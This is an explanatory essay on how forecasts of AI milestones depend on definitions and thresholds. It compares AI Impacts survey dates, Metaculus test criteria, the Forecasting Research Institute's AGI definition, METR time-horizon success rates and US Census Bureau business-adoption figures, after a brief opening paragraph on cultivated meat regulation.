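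Regulation helped vaccines more than it has held back cultivated meat. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine three weeks after the company applied, and more than half of Americans had received a dose by the time the agency granted the full licence. Singapore approved cultivated meat in 2020, but sales there stayed tiny. Believer Meats failed after obtaining regulatory clearance. State bans take away customers and may frighten investors, but high costs would keep output low even without the bans.

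## Artificial intelligence: dates that depend on the definition

Forecasters learn little about artificial intelligence (AI) by counting working units, because software is so easy to copy. They instead ask what AI can do, how reliably it does it, or how many businesses use it. The longest-running forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals.

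### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asks about two milestones that sound almost the same. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines the first, "high-level machine intelligence", as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. The second, "full automation of labour", arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

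Both questions are about feasibility. AI Impacts tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a hospital's decision to keep its human surgeons would not delay either date. The milestones are close to the prototype stage, but the machine must also cost less than the worker, a condition most prototypes would fail.

The table gives the year by which the respondents' combined forecast reaches a 50% chance, if nothing disrupts the progress of science:

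| Survey | Every task | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Late 2130s | More than 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The two dates from that round are in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio. The first milestone is therefore probable by 2045, and the second only possible.

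In the surveys, the forecast date for full automation of labour is decades later than the date for high-level machine intelligence, but it should be the same or earlier. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it must be possible to build machines for every occupation. If F is the date of full automation and M the date of high-level machine intelligence, a consistent forecaster must have P(F ≤ t) ≥ P(M ≤ t) for every year t. Individual researchers may not have contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts asks different respondents the two questions.

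According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and questions may contribute. One possible reason is that, just before the question, respondents in the occupations group consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name one that they expect to be among the last to become automatable. They then have a hard case in mind when they give a date for all occupations, while the other group may read "every task" as something like "work in general". Taking "all" literally makes a large difference. If there were only 100 occupations, and each independently had a 99% chance of being automatable by some date, the chance that all of them were would be 37%.

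Another possibility is that respondents think about adoption despite the instruction. The blogger TheZvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests they may expect people to bar AI from at least one job. The word "occupation" brings licences, unions and employers to mind more than "task" does. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Researchers could help test it by asking the same people both questions and then asking them to explain any difference.

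The gap is also much smaller at low probabilities, only ten years at 10%. The combined 2023 forecasts reached a 10% chance in 2027 for every task and in 2037 for all occupations. The 69-year gap at 50% therefore comes largely from people who thought full automation might take a century or more. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves, so a date as late as 2116 depends partly on the curves' shape.

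The form of the question also affects the dates. What AI Impacts calls the fixed-years framing, in which respondents give a probability for a stated year, tends to produce later dates than the fixed-probabilities framing, in which they give a year for a stated probability. AI Impacts uses both framings for both milestones, so framing can't explain the gap between the milestones, but the 2042 date depends partly on how AI Impacts combined the two framings.

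"High-level machine intelligence" has also had more than one meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap but defines the term as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", wording from an older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. "Most professions" is a far easier threshold than "every task", and matching a typical person is easier than being better and cheaper. Combining the review's definition with the AI Impacts date would therefore misstate the forecast.

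The 2042 date has other weaknesses. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were 21 months old when they were published. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take people hours to days. The date moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and another five years in the next one, so the same researchers would probably give an earlier date today.

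### What a laboratory could do within a year

AI Impacts also asks respondents about dozens of single milestones, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in less than a year, get AI to do it, whether or not any laboratory would choose to.

The rule avoids the problem that Kott and Perconti had with deployed weapons, because a lack of interest cannot make a forecast wrong. But it makes the forecast hard to check. If a laboratory starts work on a task in March 2028 and succeeds in November, the task was feasible by March at the latest. If no laboratory tries, judges have no event to observe and can only ask experts for their opinion. Rodney Brooks's date for a home robot, by contrast, depends on an actual demonstration.

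This threshold can come before every stage on the scale except consistency with physics, because the machine does not have to exist yet. In the 2023 survey, researchers thought that several milestones had at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including the payment website and the fine-tuning of a language model (training it further for a particular purpose). A company that wants to buy such a system would need to add up to a year for the laboratory's work, plus the time needed to turn the result into a product.

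### Metaculus: "weakly general" and "general" AI

Metaculus lists tests instead of relying on hypothetical laboratories. Its two long-running questions each require a single system to pass every listed test. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives the criteria for the easier question, and Longterm Wiki has a copy of the criteria for the harder one.

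| Component | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences whose pronouns only common sense can resolve | 90% on average, and at least 75% in each subject, on a broad set of exam questions |
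| Mathematics or programming | A mathematics score in the top quarter of students on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems, each at the first attempt |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from its instructions, with suitable robot hardware |
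| Human comparison | A typical college-educated person could easily do all of it | At least some people could do all of it |
| Median forecast in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The medians are about four years apart. The robot test probably accounts for much of the difference, because it is the only component that needs a body. Someone interested in office work could reasonably ignore that test, but then neither date is the forecast they need.

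When a system has to pass every test, the last one it passes determines the date. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the level that Metaculus set, though the test did not meet all of Metaculus's conditions. The same system must also learn an Atari game from 1984, which is a more awkward requirement because it has little commercial value. The Loebner contest has not taken place since 2019. A system could therefore have all the required abilities for years before anybody tests them together.

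This may help explain why the forecast hardly responded to recent progress. In a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median forecast was October 2027. By July 2026, the median had moved ten months later, although AI had improved a great deal. Forecasters may also have changed their minds about how strictly Metaculus will apply the criteria.

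A developer's "confident credible statement" that its system meets the criteria can also settle the easier question, so an announcement might be enough even if nobody outside the company has used the system.

The name of the easier milestone in that question has also changed, from "the first Artificial General Intelligence" in the older copy to "weakly general AI" in the current title. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Anyone who compares an old Metaculus date for "AGI" with the current date for "general AI" is comparing different tests.

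### The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute sets a much higher threshold. Under its definition, an AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An AI that passed a law exam but did the job only as well as most lawyers would not qualify.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey of April and May 2026. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that, or more exactly the chance that most of the panel will agree by then that AGI exists, at 80%. Together these figures imply roughly

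P(AGI by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

AGI by 2050 is therefore possible but not probable, so the headline "experts expect AGI in 2050" would be misleading. The unconditional probability reaches 50% only after 2050, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. This calculation is approximate because it combines medians from two separate questions.

Definitions do not explain all the differences in date. AI Impacts' "every task" threshold includes plumbing and surgery and adds a price condition, so it is in most respects harder to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's. Yet the researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave an earlier date. The two organizations asked different people. The institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who build AI.

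Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. About 22% (23 people) said such a system already exists, but with so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 31% even if the sample was random. The researchers could all examine the same systems, so they disagree about existing technology as well as future technology.

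In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates separately when AI will be able to do most knowledge work and when it will be widely used for it. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs, is under three years, and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Adding the two medians puts widespread use at around 2044, though medians do not add exactly. On his figures, AI is more likely than not to be able to do these jobs by 2040, but the chance that it will be doing half of them by then is probably below 50%.

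### How often does it have to succeed?

Every definition so far leaves open how often an AI system may fail. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this directly. It times people with the right skills on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time the tasks take people. METR uses the curve to find the task length at which the system succeeds at a chosen rate.

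On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, managed tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR uses a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so these two points are enough to calculate others:

| Required success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% (calculated) | About 7 minutes |
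| 95% (calculated) | About 2 minutes |

The calculated rows are rough. At high success rates, a few faulty tasks can distort the result, and the curve may have the wrong shape.

Whether a 50% success rate counts as having a skill depends on how hard the results are to check. If an automatic test shows whether a program works, a user can discard the failures and try again, and would need two attempts on average if the attempts were independent. In practice, a system that fails once is more likely to fail again on the same task. If checking takes an expert almost as long as doing the work, a 50% success rate is of little use. Even 80% is low for work with many steps. A project with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, would succeed only 11% of the time if any failure ruined the result.

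*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes on a revised set of tasks, so the figure depends somewhat on the tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more at 50% success, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 no longer describe the best AI, but they still show how much the required success rate matters.

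The required success rate also affects the forecast date. The task length at a 50% success rate, 4 hours 49 minutes, is 3.4 doublings above the 27 minutes at 80%. If both lengths double every four months, AI will reach any given length at 80% about 14 months after it does at 50%. If they double every seven months, the delay is two years.

The delay may be longer outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations, and experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of the results. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues found steady improvement across many tasks, which they call a rising tide, and little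 evidence of crashing waves, in which AI suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks.

If a skill improves gradually, it doesn't become available at any obvious moment, so the date depends on the threshold. The next table extends the line from 60% to 70% on the logistic scale. It is only an illustration because it uses two rounded figures.

| Required success rate on 1.5-hour text tasks | Approximate date |
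|---|---|
| 70% | Third quarter of 2025 |
| 80% | Early 2027 |
| 90% | Mid-2029 |
| 95% | Mid-2031 |
| 99% | 2036 |

Mertens and colleagues project that AI will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if recent trends continue. AI that succeeds at such tasks 80% of the time is therefore probable by the end of 2030, while a 99% success rate is at most possible.

They also set the quality required at "minimally sufficient". An employer who wants better than acceptable work would have to wait longer. The tasks are limited to those a language model can attempt from text alone, which leaves out meetings, phone calls and much other everyday work. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that success on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, may not carry over to real work. None of these measurements shows a working unit in the strict sense, because the testers chose the tasks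 and nobody depended on the results.

### Firms that use AI

Surveys of businesses measure ordinary use, but their results also depend on the wording. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of American firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked about use "in producing goods or services". By that measure, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization.

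The Bureau then changed the question to ask about use "in any business function". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that the first result was 18%. Ramp sells financial software and has its own figures on AI spending, so it has an interest in the subject, but its criticism of the old question is reasonable. A software company may not have known how to answer, since it does not produce goods as a factory does. A firm that used AI only for accounts or marketing could truthfully have said no.

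Most of the jump therefore came from the new question. Poleg estimates in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* that the old measure was growing by 4.4 percentage points a year after August 2024. At that rate, it would have taken almost two more years, until the middle of 2027, to rise from 10% to 18%. A forecast that 15% of American firms would use AI by the end of 2025 would have been right only under the new wording.

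The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, under the new wording, 17% to 20% of firms were using AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), that the share using AI had reached 22%, so the firms' expectations seem to have been about right.

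The share also depends on whether the Bureau counts firms or workers. AI was used by 37% of firms with at least 250 employees and 32% of those with 100 to 249, but the national figure counts each firm once, whatever its size. A hypothetical economy might have 99 firms of 10 people, 17 of which use AI, and one firm of 1,000 people that also uses it. Only 18% of the firms use AI, but 59% of the workers work for a firm that does.

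A firm can answer yes if one employee used AI once in two weeks, so the share of firms using AI overstates how much work it does. The share of workers using it would still overstate this. Hours are a stricter measure. Portfolio reports that the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. The Census Bureau found in 2025 that 18% of firms used AI.
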